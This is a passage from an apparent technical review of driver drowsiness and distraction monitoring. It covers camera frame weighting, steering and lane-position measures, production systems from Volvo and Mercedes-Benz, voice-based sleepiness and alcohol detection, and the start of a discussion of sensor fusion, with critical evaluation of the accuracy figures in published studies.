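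The simplest use is to weight each frame from 0 to 1 so that poor frames count for less. In an invented one-minute example, the camera has a clear view for 40 seconds, and the driver's eyes are closed for 6 of them. For the other 20 seconds, the car is heading into low sun, and the software marks the eyes as closed for 10 seconds, mostly because the driver is squinting.

- With equal weights, PERCLOS is 16 ÷ 60, or 27%.
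- With a weight of 0.2 for the seconds in the sun, it is (6 + 0.2 × 10) ÷ (40 + 0.2 × 20), or 18%.
- If the system ignores those seconds altogether, it is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%.

A system with a 20% warning threshold would give a false alarm in the first case and no alarm in the other two. Fridman and colleagues' confidence filter is an extreme version of the same idea, with weights of only 0 and 1. Their gain from 65.0% to 91.4% suggests that discarding doubtful frames can help a lot, though the filter used the classifier's confidence and did not measure light.

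Weighting can also hide danger. When a driver's head drops forward, the camera gets poor images of the eyes, and a system that discards them loses its best evidence. A separate light reading is most useful in these cases. Glare is a likely explanation if the face disappears as the sun hits the camera, but if it disappears in steady light, the driver has probably turned away or slumped, and the system should treat the loss as a possible warning sign.

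The system also has to track how much usable video it has. A PERCLOS of 15% is more reliable when it is based on 55 usable seconds than on 10. When there is too little usable video, the system should report the driver's state as unknown, and a car with other sensors can then rely more on those. If a driver wears infrared-blocking sunglasses for the whole trip, weighting the frames differently cannot help because the camera never sees the eyes, so the car has to detect drowsiness from another signal, such as steering.

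## Reading steering, lane position and vehicle motion

A car's own sensors can provide evidence about the driver when a driver-facing camera cannot. Cars with stability control already measure steering angle, speed and rotation, and many also have a forward camera that tracks lane markings. A monitoring system can use these signals without extra hardware and without filming the driver. However, the signals describe how the car moves, which many things besides drowsiness can affect.

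### How drowsiness changes steering

Staying in a lane takes constant small corrections. A gust or a slope in the road pushes the car sideways, and an alert driver turns the wheel slightly to bring it back, usually without thinking about it. Krajewski, Sommer and colleagues describe how fatigue changes this in *Steering Wheel Behavior Based Estimation of Fatigue*. The small, smooth corrections become rarer, the car drifts slowly, and the driver then makes a large, fast correction.

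Both changes make sense if a drowsy driver notices drift later. Suppose a car drifts sideways at 20 centimetres a second. A driver who reacts after half a second has to recover 10 centimetres, which takes only a slight turn of the wheel. After three seconds, the distance is 60 centimetres, most of the gap between a car and the lane marking on a typical motorway. A driver who reacts that late is likely to turn the wheel hard and may overshoot, which starts a new drift the other way, so the car's position in the lane varies more.

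### Measuring the changes

The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation of lane position (SDLP), which is how far the car typically strays from its own average position. That average need not be the middle of the lane. The table gives two invented series of lane positions, recorded once a second and measured in centimetres to the right of the lane's centre.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
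|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert driver | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Drowsy driver | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0 |

Both cars have an average lane position of 20 centimetres. Each car's standard deviation of lane position (SDLP) is the square root of the average squared difference between its readings and 20 centimetres.

- For the alert driver, the squares add up to 400, so the SDLP is √(400 ÷ 8) = 7.1 cm.
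- For the drowsy driver, they add up to 2,400, so the SDLP is √(2,400 ÷ 8) = 17.3 cm.

Real measurements cover many minutes, and researchers first have to remove lane changes, because one deliberate move of three metres or more would outweigh all the other movement in the data. In *Fit for purpose of on-the-road driving and simulated driving*, Koopmans, Doll and colleagues (2023) discard the data from three seconds before each lane change to three seconds after it.

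The drowsy driver's eight readings would give an SDLP of 17.3 cm in any order, so SDLP cannot distinguish a slow drift and a jerk back from rapid weaving, but steering measures can. One such measure is the steering reversal rate, the number of times per second or minute that the driver changes the direction of steering by at least a minimum angle. *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving* sets the minimum at 2 degrees and counts a reversal only when the wheel passes through its central position.

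The choice of minimum angle can change the result. *Detecting Driver Drowsiness Based on Sensors* cites an experiment in which sleep-deprived drivers made fewer reversals, and describes research that counted only movements between 0.5 and 5 degrees. Drowsy drivers make fewer small corrections and more large ones. A much higher minimum would count mainly the large ones, so the same driver's rate could rise instead of fall.

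### What accelerometers and gyroscopes add

An inertial sensor combines an accelerometer, which measures acceleration, with a gyroscope, which measures rotation. Harsh braking produces a strong backward acceleration. A swerve produces a sideways acceleration and a sudden change in yaw rate, which is how fast the car is turning left or right. In a steady bend, the sideways acceleration equals the speed multiplied by the yaw rate in radians per second. At 100 km/h, a yaw rate of 5 degrees per second gives a sideways acceleration of 2.4 m/s², about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

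These events are ambiguous on their own, since an alert driver also brakes hard when a child runs into the road. Motion data is more useful as context for other signals. For example, a camera may detect that the driver has looked left for a second and a half. If the gyroscope shows the car turning left at low speed, the driver is probably checking a mirror or the side road. If the car is doing 110 km/h with a yaw rate near zero, it is on a straight road, and the same glance is more worrying. However, careful drivers check the mirror before they turn, so the system needs another clue, such as the indicator, or has to wait a moment before deciding.

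Inertial sensors cannot replace a lane camera for long. Software has to add up acceleration readings twice to get position, and small errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² puts the estimated position off by 18 metres after a minute. Friedrichs, Miksch and Yang (2010), in *Estimation of Lane Data-based Features by Odometric Vehicle Data*, therefore try to estimate measures of lane keeping from the car's motion when the markings or the camera are missing.

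The sensor's location also matters. A sensor fixed to the car has a known orientation and measures only the car's motion, while a phone may sit at any angle and can slip in its holder. If the phone tilts sideways by 5 degrees, gravity adds 0.85 m/s² to its sideways reading, as if the car were in a gentle bend.

Phone data is also easy to misuse. Lee and Chung (2012), in *A Smartphone-Based Driver Safety Monitoring System Using Data Fusion*, calculate the car's speed by taking the phone's total acceleration, subtracting gravity and multiplying by 3.6. The result is an acceleration, not a speed, so a car travelling steadily at 100 km/h on a smooth, straight road would have a calculated speed of zero. They tested the system with a driving simulation on a screen, so their results provide little evidence of how well phones work in moving cars.

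A wristband measures the arm's movement as well as the car's, so reaching for a switch can look like a jolt of the car. Its main attraction is that it can also measure the pulse. *Trends and Future Prospects of the Drowsiness Detection and Estimation Technology* (Arakawa, 2021) describes a simulator study in which software detected drowsiness from wrist sensors with over 92% accuracy in what the researchers called the user-dependent scenario. The signal was physiological, so the result is not evidence that wrist motion can be used to detect drowsiness.

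### Volvo in 2007 and Mercedes-Benz in 2009

Volvo Cars (2007) announced Driver Alert Control that August as an option on three models. A forward camera tracks the lane markings, and the system compares the course of the road with the driver's steering. According to Volvo Cars' *Driver Alert Control*, a page from the owner's manual, the system switches on above 65 km/h, stays on as long as the speed remains above 60 km/h, and is not intended for city traffic. The gap stops it from switching on and off repeatedly at about 65 km/h.

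Friedrichs (2020), in *Driver Alertness Monitoring using Steering, Lane Keeping and Eye Tracking Data*, writes that Volvo's system uses only lane position, yaw rate and speed. This simplicity makes the system easy for drivers to understand, but Friedrichs thinks it also makes it less accurate. The warning is also easy to set off deliberately. Friedrichs helped develop the competing Mercedes-Benz system, so his opinion on accuracy isn't neutral.

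Attention Assist, which Mercedes-Benz developed over seven years, mainly measures how often the driver stops steering for a moment and then makes a sudden correction, the pattern that late reactions would produce. Many of its more than 70 other parameters help distinguish these corrections from ones with another explanation, such as wind, a rough road, a lane change or the driver pressing buttons. The system also uses the time of day and the length of the drive.

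Attention Assist works between 80 and 180 km/h. It builds a profile of the driver's steering during the first few minutes and compares later steering with it. It builds a new profile when the engine restarts or the driver changes. Like an eyelid baseline, the profile is less reliable if the driver is already drowsy at the start.

### When other things move the car

Side wind makes an alert driver correct the steering more often and can push the car around in its lane. Friedrichs and Yang (2010), in *Drowsiness Monitoring by Steering and Lane Data Based Features*, detect it by comparing the measured sideways acceleration with the value expected from the steering angle and speed. A large difference suggests wind or a sloping road surface. They detect bumps mainly from the wheel-rotation sensors.

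Their software ignores steering data in strong wind, on rough roads, in bends, during lane changes, and while the driver accelerates or brakes. This prevents false alarms, but the system can't detect drowsiness from steering at those times. On a winding road in strong wind, it may have very little steering data left.

Systems that rely on lane position also have trouble when rain, snow or worn paint hides the markings, though steering data is still available then. Neither kind of system is much use in town, where junctions, parked cars and frequent turns hide the small corrections. Both production systems therefore switch off at low speeds, and the European Union's rules for drowsiness warnings also set a minimum speed.

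Drivers also differ widely in how often they leave their lane. Friedrichs and Yang found that some almost never did, while others did so more than 50 times an hour. The direction of drift varies too. Friedrichs and Yang observed that sleepy drivers tended to keep closer to the right-hand edge of the lane, but Hallvig, Anund and colleagues (2013), in *Sleepy driving on the real road and in the simulator*, found that drivers moved to the left at night.

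A personal baseline helps with these differences, but not when an alert driver becomes careless. Friedrichs and Yang noticed that many people steered sloppily on an empty motorway or while talking, and that this looked exactly like drowsy driving. A warning might still be reasonable then, but advising the driver to take a coffee break would be wrong.

### Tests of vehicle signals alone

Some simulator studies report high accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues had 12 people drive a simulator between 1 and 8 in the morning. Their software calculated 1,251 measures from each four-minute stretch of steering and classified the driver as strongly fatigued or not. It was right 86.1% of the time, with a sensitivity of 77.4% and a specificity of 93.3%. However, the researchers had trained it on other drives by the same people and removed borderline cases. Using all 1,251 measures did not improve accuracy,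 since 88 simple ones gave 87.3% on their own.

Steering can also give an early sign of danger. *A Review of Recent Developments in Driver Drowsiness Detection Systems* describes a method by McDonald and colleagues that used steering angle to detect drowsiness six seconds in advance with 79% accuracy, which was more accurate than PERCLOS. Six seconds is enough for a warning to be useful, since a car at 100 km/h travels 167 metres in that time.

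The highest reported accuracies may be inflated. *Driver Drowsiness Detection Based on Steering Wheel Data* reported 98% accuracy in a simulator. Nakagama, Ishii and Yoshizoe (2025), in *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection*, rebuilt the method and ran it on public simulator data from 82 people. It reached 97% accuracy on its training data, but on held-out data accuracy fell to 65% and the AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suspect that the original figure was also measured on training data. This is plausible but not certain, because they used different drivers and took their drowsiness labels from EEG instead of KSS ratings.

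They also rebuilt a method that used vehicle motion to detect distraction by phone calls. Its reported accuracy was 91%, but in the closest match to the original test, the rebuilt version had an accuracy of 76% and an AUC of 0.50. It caught every distracted case, but its precision was also 76%, so it must have classified every case as distracted.

Nakagama and colleagues' method combined all the measures from the older methods and did much better, with 88% accuracy and an AUC of 0.85. The AUC is encouraging, but a detector that never warned anyone would have had an accuracy of about 83%, because the precision of 64% and sensitivity of 70% imply that only about 17% of the test cases were drowsy. The labels are also doubtful, because the researchers called the top 22.2% of EEG scores "drowsy", which would label some driving as drowsy even if everyone had been wide awake.

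*Online Detection of Driver Fatigue Using Steering Wheel Angles* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested drowsiness detection from steering alone on a Chinese motorway. Three experts watched video of the drivers' faces and labelled 191 one-minute samples. The software classified 78% of them correctly, but it missed 15 of the 99 drowsy minutes and labelled 27 of the 92 awake ones drowsy. If each of those 27 errors set off a warning, an alert driver would get about 18 false alarms an hour. This figure is optimistic because the researchers discarded bends and lane changes, along with four drivers who never became drowsy, for whom any alarm would have been false.

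Friedrichs and Yang had far more road data, from 204 drives by 54 people covering 52,768 kilometres. They compared each measure with the drivers' KSS ratings, collected every 15 minutes. Among the measures their software selected most often, a time-of-day score had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.49. No steering measure exceeded 0.32 in either direction. The correlation was 0.16 for the rate of sudden corrections and only 0.06 for the spread of lane position.

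Time of day helps estimate risk, but it can't distinguish a drowsy driver from an alert one on the road at the same hour. A system that relies heavily on it will warn alert night workers and may miss someone who is exhausted at noon.

A neural network that combined 11 measures gave better results. It classified driving as awake, questionable or drowsy, and was wrong 16.6% of the time on new drives, some of which may have been by drivers it was trained on. When it classified a driver as drowsy, the driver's own rating was also drowsy 54.6% of the time and questionable the rest of the time.

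### Why simulators give better results

Koopmans and colleagues tested the same 24 young men in a simulator and on a Dutch main road, after a night's sleep and after a night without sleep. The sleepless night raised average SDLP by about 10 cm in the simulator, from 30.1 cm, but by only 2.8 cm on the road, from 21.3 cm.

A rise of 2.8 cm matters for safety, since *The Effect of Partial Sleep Deprivation and Time-on-Task* treats 2.5 cm as the point at which crash risk increases. But a rise of this size is hard to detect in one person. When Koopmans and colleagues compared rested drives in the morning and afternoon, the normal range of differences was from a fall of 2.6 cm to a rise of 4.3 cm. A well-rested driver could therefore show a larger rise than a sleepless night causes on average.

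The simulator also did not reliably predict which men would drive worst on the road. Their SDLPs in the simulator and on the road had a correlation of 0.63 when they were rested. After the sleepless night, the correlation was only 0.31, which could have been due to chance.

Hallvig and colleagues also found that night driving affected lane position more in a simulator than on a real road, even though their simulator was an advanced one with a moving base. Their ten drivers were sleepier in the simulator than on the road. Koopmans and colleagues suggest other reasons for the difference: drivers can't be hurt in a simulator crash, they may not feel the car's movement properly, and a real steering wheel tends to return to the centre by itself. Road experiments also have to stop before drivers become dangerously sleepy, so they contain fewer of the extreme cases that are easiest to detect.

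Engineers should therefore not expect accuracy measured in a simulator to hold on the road. After working with more than 1.5 million kilometres of road data, Friedrichs concluded that indirect methods had reached their limits and that eye tracking had more potential. This is strong testimony because Friedrichs helped build one of the best-known steering-based systems.

### When the car does the steering

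Lane-centring assistance steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane, while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. The steering angle, lane position and yaw rate then mostly reflect the software's corrections. Deans and colleagues cite a review for the American road-safety regulator that concluded steering is not a suitable sign of drowsiness in such cars.

When lane-keeping assistance is on, using steering and lane-position signals to monitor the driver could be worse than having no signal. If the driver falls asleep, the car may still hold its lane smoothly, with a low standard deviation of lane position (SDLP) and no sudden corrections, and the monitoring system would classify this as excellent driving. The system therefore has to stop using these measures while the assistance is on. It should also avoid learning the driver's baseline during that time,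 or it may later mistake ordinary human steering for drowsiness.

Some cars instead check for hands on the wheel by measuring the small forces the driver applies to it. Drivers have defeated this check by hanging weights on the wheel, and a drowsy driver can keep holding it. Drivers use lane centring mainly on motorways, where steering and lane measures would otherwise work best. A car with lane centring therefore needs a camera or another direct measure of the driver.

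## Reading the driver's speech

A microphone still works when the car steers itself, and many cars already have one for phone calls and voice commands. A monitoring system could use it to listen for changes in the driver's voice that may come from tiredness, detect conversations that may distract the driver, or ask a question and judge the reply. Researchers have concentrated on detecting tiredness from the voice, with modest results so far.

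### How tiredness may change the voice

A speaker forms an idea, chooses words and sends commands to the muscles. The lungs, vocal folds, tongue and lips then produce the sound. Martin, Rouas and colleagues (2021) add in *How to Design a Relevant Corpus for Sleepiness Detection Through Voice?* that speakers listen to themselves and correct their speech.

Tiredness could interfere at any of these points. Slower planning would mean longer pauses and fewer words a minute. Krajewski, Batliner and Golz (2009) point to lower muscle tension and body temperature. Slack vocal folds vibrate more slowly, which lowers the pitch. Weak breaths make the voice quieter, and small, slow movements of the tongue and lips blur the consonants.

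Tiredness affects people's voices differently. Early studies broadly described tired speakers as slow, flat and quiet. Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis*, had 22 women read aloud from *The Count of Monte Cristo* before and after two nights of at most three hours' sleep. Average pitch, pitch variation, creakiness and breathiness each rose in some women and fell in others. When the researchers trained software on each woman separately, it associated tiredness with a flatter voice in some and a more animated one in others, possibly because some people compensate for being tired.

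In *A Conversational Platform (Okaya) for Multimodal Digital Biomarkers*, a study of a health app, pitch even rose with fatigue (correlation 0.84), though the significance levels imply that only about eight people provided the data. Still, a system that treated low pitch as a sign of tiredness would probably be wrong about many drivers.

### From microphone to score

The software first has to separate the driver's speech from the passengers, the radio and the navigation voice. If the car has two microphones and one is 30 centimetres further from the driver's mouth, the driver's voice reaches it about 0.9 milliseconds later. The software can use that delay to give more weight to sound from the driver's seat. It can also subtract what the car's own loudspeakers are playing, because the car already has that signal.

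Road noise is harder to remove because it is strongest at low frequencies, which overlap with the pitch of the voice. A filter that suppresses the noise can also suppress breathiness or the quiet end of a word. Noise also makes people raise their voices, so a tired driver at 120 km/h may sound more energetic than an alert one at traffic lights.

Next, the software cuts the speech into phrases or short slices and calculates features, which are numbers that describe the sound. Spectral features describe how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. The most common are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). To calculate them, the software measures the energy at each frequency in a slice of a few hundredths of a second, groups the frequencies roughly as human hearing does, takes logarithms and compresses the result into about a dozen numbers. Tongue and lip positions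 affect these numbers, so MFCCs can reflect slurred speech. Comparing neighbouring slices can also help estimate speaking rate, and Ravi, Park and colleagues propose a measure of this kind in *Voice Quality and Between-Frame Entropy for Sleepiness Estimation*.

Voice-quality features describe how regularly the vocal folds vibrate. Jitter is the variation in length from one vibration to the next, and shimmer is the variation in loudness. If four consecutive vibrations last 10.0, 10.2, 9.9 and 10.1 milliseconds, they differ by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 milliseconds. The average difference is 0.23 milliseconds, so the jitter is 2.3% of the average length. The harmonics-to-noise ratio falls when the voice gets breathy or hoarse.

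The newest method uses speech embeddings. Developers train a large neural network on many hours of recorded speech, often by hiding parts of the sound and having the network predict them. The network then converts any new recording into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. No single number has a plain meaning, but together they capture a lot about the words, the speaker and how they were speaking.

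Finally, a classifier trained on labelled recordings turns the features into a score. If a phrase has been cut into several slices, the classifier scores each one, and the software takes the average or median.

### Two challenges and a plateau

Interspeech, a yearly conference on speech research, has twice run a competition to detect sleepiness from the voice. All entrants trained their systems on the same recordings, and the organisers kept the labels of the test recordings secret.

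*The INTERSPEECH 2011 Speaker State Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and colleagues, 2011) provided 21 hours of speech from 99 people in sleep-deprivation studies, some of it recorded in a car. Each label averaged the speaker's own rating on a ten-point version of the KSS with the ratings of two trained assistants. Speech rated above 7.5 counted as sleepy. The organisers scored entries by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50%. Their own system scored 70.3% on new speakers, and the winning entry scored 71.7%.

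If that winner made both kinds of error equally often, it would label about 28% of alert recordings as sleepy. An alert driver who gave ten voice commands on a trip would then set off about three false alarms.

The 2019 competition was more ambitious because entrants had to predict the KSS rating itself. Schuller, Batliner and colleagues (2019), in *The INTERSPEECH 2019 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge*, supplied 16,462 clips from 915 people, recorded in quiet rooms and averaging about four seconds. They scored entries by rank correlation, which is 1 when the software ranks the clips correctly by sleepiness and 0 when its ranking is unrelated to the correct one. The organisers' system reached 0.343 and the winner 0.387.

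One of the organisers' simpler systems did worst on the sleepiest clips, the ones that matter most on the road. Of the 179 practice clips rated 9, the highest level of sleepiness, it scored only five above 7. It scored three-quarters of them 5 or 6, because middling ratings were much more common in the training data.

Newer neural networks have not helped much. *How does human hearing estimates sleepiness from speech?* (Martin, Salin and colleagues, 2024) lists four later attempts on the 2019 recordings, with correlations from 0.325 to 0.383, all below the 2019 winner's.

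A much larger collection of recordings seems to have given better results. *Speech Tasks Relevant to Sleepiness Determined with Deep Transfer Learning* (2021) uses recordings of 6,650 people doing 12 speaking tasks and reports an F1 of 0.81 for distinguishing sleepy from non-sleepy speakers. F1 depends heavily on how many people count as sleepy. If half did, software that called everyone sleepy would score 0.67.

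### Can people hear it?

If listeners can't hear sleepiness in these clips either, the task may be impossible. *Prediction of Sleepiness Ratings from Voice by Man and Machine* (Huckvale, Beke and Ikushima, 2020) tested this by having 26 English speakers rate 90 of the 2019 clips. Their averaged ratings correlated with the labels at about 0.7, far better than any software's.

The result did not replicate well. Martin, Rouas and colleagues played the clips to 30 French speakers in a study with the same title as the original, *Prediction of Sleepiness Ratings from Voice by Man and Machine*. The correlation for averaged ratings fell to 0.41, and balanced accuracy fell from 93.6% to 69.6%. Individual ratings had weaker correlations in both studies, at 0.25 and 0.32. Listeners who knew some German, the language of the clips, did no better than those who knew none.

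Listeners may also judge sleepiness by the wrong cues. Martin, Salin and colleagues trained simple software to imitate each French listener, then checked which features it relied on. Many listeners seemed to associate sleepiness with longer unvoiced stretches and fewer peaks of loudness, which fits the slow, flat voice described in the early studies. But both features were almost unrelated to the clips' sleepiness labels. The researchers suspect that the labels partly explain this, because they average self-ratings and observers' ratings, a measure that sleep medicine does not use.

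Huckvale and colleagues blame the way the 2019 collection was made. Each person recorded many clips in a session of an hour or less, during which their sleepiness can hardly have changed. If Anna recorded all her clips at midnight and Ben recorded all his at nine in the morning, software can get the training clips right by recognising who is speaking, which doesn't help it judge a stranger. The 2011 recordings have a related flaw. Martin and colleagues found that the number of recordings per person ranged from 3 to 909.

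It is also unclear which kind of sleepiness a voice system should predict. The same researchers studied 106 sleep-clinic patients who read aloud and gave a KSS rating before each of five daytime naps. The ratings had practically no correlation (−0.03) with how quickly the patients then fell asleep, so a system could predict one of these measures accurately and fail on the other.

Thoret and colleagues avoided the problem with speaker identity by recording each woman both rested and short of sleep. Their software had a balanced accuracy of 77% when the training data included other clips of the same women, but only 56% on women who were not in the training data. Training a separate model for each woman raised the average to 86%. Some of that accuracy may come from differences between recording sessions, since the software could also partly distinguish two sessions in which the speaker was equally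 rested. But it separated rested from sleep-deprived sessions more accurately, so sleep loss did change the voices.

### Learning one person's voice

*Meta-Learning Approaches for Speaker-Dependent Voice Fatigue Models* (Polle, Norbury and colleagues, 2025) addresses this difference between people using 10,286 recordings from 1,185 shift workers, who read short texts into their own devices before and after work for two weeks. The software predicted whether the speaker had been awake for at least ten hours. Its AUC was 0.68 without any earlier recordings of the speaker, and 0.78 with six or seven, each labelled with the time since sleep.

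Most people made recordings before and after each shift, so software could learn that a "rested" recording usually comes before a "tired" one. To check for this, the researchers, who work at the London company thymia, replaced every voice with the same average voice and kept the alternating order. The AUC was 0.92 with no information from speech, so they shuffled the order for their main results.

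An AUC of 0.78 is respectable for ordinary phones and home recordings. But the estimates of hours awake were typically off by 5.0 hours, compared with about 6 hours for always guessing the average. Hours awake also differ from sleepiness. Someone who has talked to customers all day may sound tired but still be alert, and a night worker who slept badly may be too sleepy to drive safely an hour after getting up.

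### A pilot with 18 drivers

In *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*, Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026) tested speech in a vehicle cabin as a sign of alcohol rather than drowsiness. They gave licensed drivers alcohol, aiming for a breath level of 0.08%, the American legal limit, and analysed the 18 who reached it and had usable recordings. The drivers read scripted phrases while sober and again about 30 minutes after drinking. Some phrases were commands to a voice assistant, such as "Hey Lexi set my cruise control at 65 miles per hour", and others were awkward to pronounce, such as "The good public prosecutor is from Wisconsin".

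Speech-recognition software marked the time of each word so that the researchers could cut out the phrases. They then compared four kinds of features. They trained the classifier on 17 drivers and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested it on every driver. The table gives the best result for each kind of feature.

| Features | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM embeddings | 61.1% | 0.654 |
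| Voice-quality set, including pitch and loudness | 56.5% | 0.589 |
| MFCCs and other spectral features | 54.2% | 0.568 |
| wav2vec2 embeddings | 55.1% | 0.547 |

The gap between WavLM and wav2vec2 is interesting because both are large pretrained networks. Greer and colleagues think wav2vec2 learned to recognise words regardless of who says them, and so discards differences in how they are said. WavLM's training included noisy and overlapping voices, and it keeps more information about the speaker. This explanation is sensible, but with 18 drivers some of the gap could be due to chance. Accuracy varied widely between drivers, and alcohol clearly changed some people's speech but barely changed others'.

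Even 61% may be slightly too high. The best version subtracted a sober reference for each driver, which the researchers calculated from the same sober recordings that the classifier then labelled. A real car would have to use an older recording. Drivers also always did the sober reading first, so practice or boredom could account for some of the difference, although everyone had read the phrases aloud once beforehand.

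Earlier work on detecting alcohol from speech makes a figure around 60% believable. In the drunk-speech section of the 2011 competition, the organisers' system reached a balanced accuracy of 65.9%. On the same recordings, 79 human listeners averaged only 55.8% in *Attention, sobriety checkpoint!* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2011), but people outperformed the software in *Perception of alcoholic intoxication in speech* (Schiel, 2011).

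The method can also be applied to drowsiness. A car could collect short commands in the same way, and the choice of features and the differences between speakers would still matter. However, the accuracy figures for alcohol do not apply to drowsiness, which can come and go within minutes, whereas alcohol stays in the blood for hours. Speaking may also rouse a sleepy driver, but it does not make a drunk driver more sober. In addition, the drivers in the pilot recorded their phrases before the simulator drive, so they were not steering while they spoke.

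Greer and colleagues reasonably conclude that speech should only support other signals. Measuring how much it adds to video and motion requires combining the three.

### Conversation as a sign of distraction

Cognitive distraction is hard to detect from video or vehicle motion. A microphone can at least detect that the driver is talking. Software can also measure how much of the time the driver speaks and how long they take to reply, and determine whether the other voice comes from a passenger or a loudspeaker. None of this is necessary for a call through the car's own system, because the system already registers the call.

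Talking is a poor measure of distraction. A passenger who sees a lorry pulling out can stop talking, but a caller can't see the road. Chatting about the weather probably takes less attention than arguing about money, even if both last equally long. Pauses are ambiguous too. A driver who breaks off mid-sentence may be struggling with the conversation, or may have sensibly turned their attention to a junction. A microphone also can't detect that a driver is silently worrying about work.

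Data on real conversations while driving is hard to collect. *InCarEmo* includes audio and dialogue from 25 people, but they performed scripts in parked cars, so they weren't driving while they talked. Its fatigue and distraction detectors use only the video.

Detected speech is more useful as context for other warnings than as a reason to warn the driver. For example, a car could warn slightly earlier about slow traffic ahead while the driver is on a call. A warning every time somebody spoke would be intolerable, and conversation can help a tired driver stay awake.

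### A question from the car

A car can also start the exchange by asking, for example, "Would you like directions to the next rest area?" and measuring how long the driver takes to answer, whether the answer makes sense and how the voice sounds. This gets speech from a driver who would otherwise be silent, and the car can ask at a quiet moment on a straight road. If it uses the same question on many trips, it can compare the reply with the driver's usual one.

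Mistakes in the reply may be more informative than the sound of the voice. Martin and colleagues' review of speech collections reports that, among the sleep-clinic patients, voice features had a balanced accuracy of 60% in identifying those with a strong tendency to fall asleep, while counts of reading errors reached 82.6%. Those patients read texts of more than 200 words, people marked the errors by hand, and the aim was to detect long-term sleepiness. A driver can't read a page aloud, so the car would have to detect mistakes in a few spoken words.

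A question can rouse a drowsy driver for a moment, so the car may record a normal reply from someone who has a microsleep half a minute later. Martin and colleagues suspect a similar effect in the 2019 clips, where very sleepy speakers may have roused themselves for the recording. Asking the driver a question also adds a little cognitive distraction.

Silence is the most important response to a spoken check and the hardest to interpret. The driver may be asleep, busy merging, or tired of being asked. A spoken check therefore makes most sense when another sensor has already detected a possible problem. If the camera can no longer detect the driver's face, although the lighting hasn't changed, and the driver doesn't answer, there is good reason to treat the situation as an emergency.

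### Silence, noise and other people's voices

A driver alone in a car usually has nobody to talk to. If the driver gives three three-second commands on a two-hour trip, speech takes up nine seconds, or about 0.1% of the drive. A voice system also can't detect a microsleep, since people rarely talk during one. At best, it can estimate slower changes in the driver's state over the trip, and only for drivers who talk.

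Noise can also skew the software's training. If most of the sleepy recordings come from motorways at night and most of the alert ones from towns by day, a classifier can learn to recognise tyre noise instead of sleepiness. Quiet-room recordings like those of 2019 avoid this problem but provide little evidence of accuracy at driving speed. The researchers recorded the drunk speech of 2011 in a car with both a headset and a ceiling microphone, but the competition used only the headset recordings.

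A cold can make a driver sound tired. Thoret and colleagues suggest that sleep loss changes the tone of the voice partly by inflaming the throat and nose, which a cold also does. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, a review, cites a study in which speech embeddings were worse at detecting fatigue than depression or anxiety, so a system could also mistake a depressed driver for a tired one.

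Accent and language affect accuracy in ways that are hard to predict. Both Interspeech collections are almost entirely in German. Polle and colleagues' software worked about equally well for British and Spanish speakers but markedly worse for Americans, and it was also less accurate for women. Drivers speaking a language they don't know well may pause often and talk slowly while wide awake. Comparing drivers with their own earlier speech should help, but Polle and colleagues' method needs several recordings of each driver in a known state, and few drivers will want to report their sleep for a week to provide them.

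Many people will also object to a microphone that is always on, because it picks up medical calls, family arguments and passengers who never agreed to it. Calculating features in the car and deleting the sound within seconds is much better than sending recordings to a server. But embeddings can still identify the speaker, so data-protection rules may apply to them. Listening only after a wake word such as "Hey Lexi" would address much of the objection, but on most trips the system would then hear only a few seconds of speech.

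## Combining the signals into one estimate

Cameras, vehicle sensors and microphones fail in different situations. For example, sunglasses can hide the driver's eyes from a camera but don't affect steering data. A system that combines the signals can keep working when one fails, and its warnings are better supported when two signals agree. But several experiments have found that a combination can be less accurate than its best signal alone.

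### Putting the signals on one timeline

Software can combine measurements only if it can match those taken at the same moment. In *UL-DD*, Bodaghi, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had to match data from sensors that ran at very different rates while recording 19 people in a truck simulator. Most participants drove once when alert and once when drowsy.

| Signal | Measurements per second |
|---|---|
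| Video of the face and body, simulator data | 60 |
| Wrist acceleration | 32 |
| Skin conductance and temperature | 4 |
| Grip on the steering wheel | 3 |
| Heart rate | 1 |
| Blood oxygen | 0.5 |

The best solution is to run every device from one clock. If that isn't practical, each device can timestamp its measurements. Bodaghi and colleagues used the wristbands' timestamps and wrote down when each session started and ended. For the simulator data, they watched the video to find when the simulation began. This is accurate enough for drowsiness ratings that drivers give every four minutes, but it might not be accurate enough to match a glance with a turn of the steering wheel.

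Separate clocks also drift apart. If one runs 50 parts per million faster than another, they differ by 0.18 seconds after an hour. Even without drift, a timestamp can be late if the device adds it after processing the measurement. Suppose a driver's eyes open after a microsleep and the driver jerks the wheel 0.2 seconds later. If the camera software stamps its frames 0.3 seconds late, the jerk will seem to come before the eyes opened.

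Bodaghi and colleagues converted all the signals to four measurements a second so that they could compare them. The measurements are then 0.25 seconds apart, so a blink lasting 0.2 seconds can fall between two of them and be missed. It is safer to measure blinks at the full frame rate and then convert the results. Converting a slow signal to a faster rate adds data but no new information. Each blood-oxygen reading, for example, becomes eight rows.

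Designers also have to choose how much of the recent past the software uses. A two-second glance at a phone takes up only 3% of a one-minute window, so an average over the minute would hide it. *Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) uses 1.6 seconds of video to judge whether a driver is ready to take over from an automated car. Detecting drowsiness requires minutes of data, because PERCLOS and lane variation mean little over a few seconds. A system can therefore keep one estimate of distraction, updated several times a second, and another of drowsiness, covering the last few minutes. Speech arrives irregularly, so the system also needs a rule for how quickly to discount old replies.

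### Early, late and intermediate fusion

Early fusion puts the measurements from all the sensors into one list, which goes to a single classifier. For one minute of driving, the list might contain PERCLOS, the longest glance away from the road, the standard deviation of lane position and the average yaw rate. The classifier can then learn how the measurements relate to each other. For example, it can learn that a long glance to the left is less likely to indicate distraction during a left turn.

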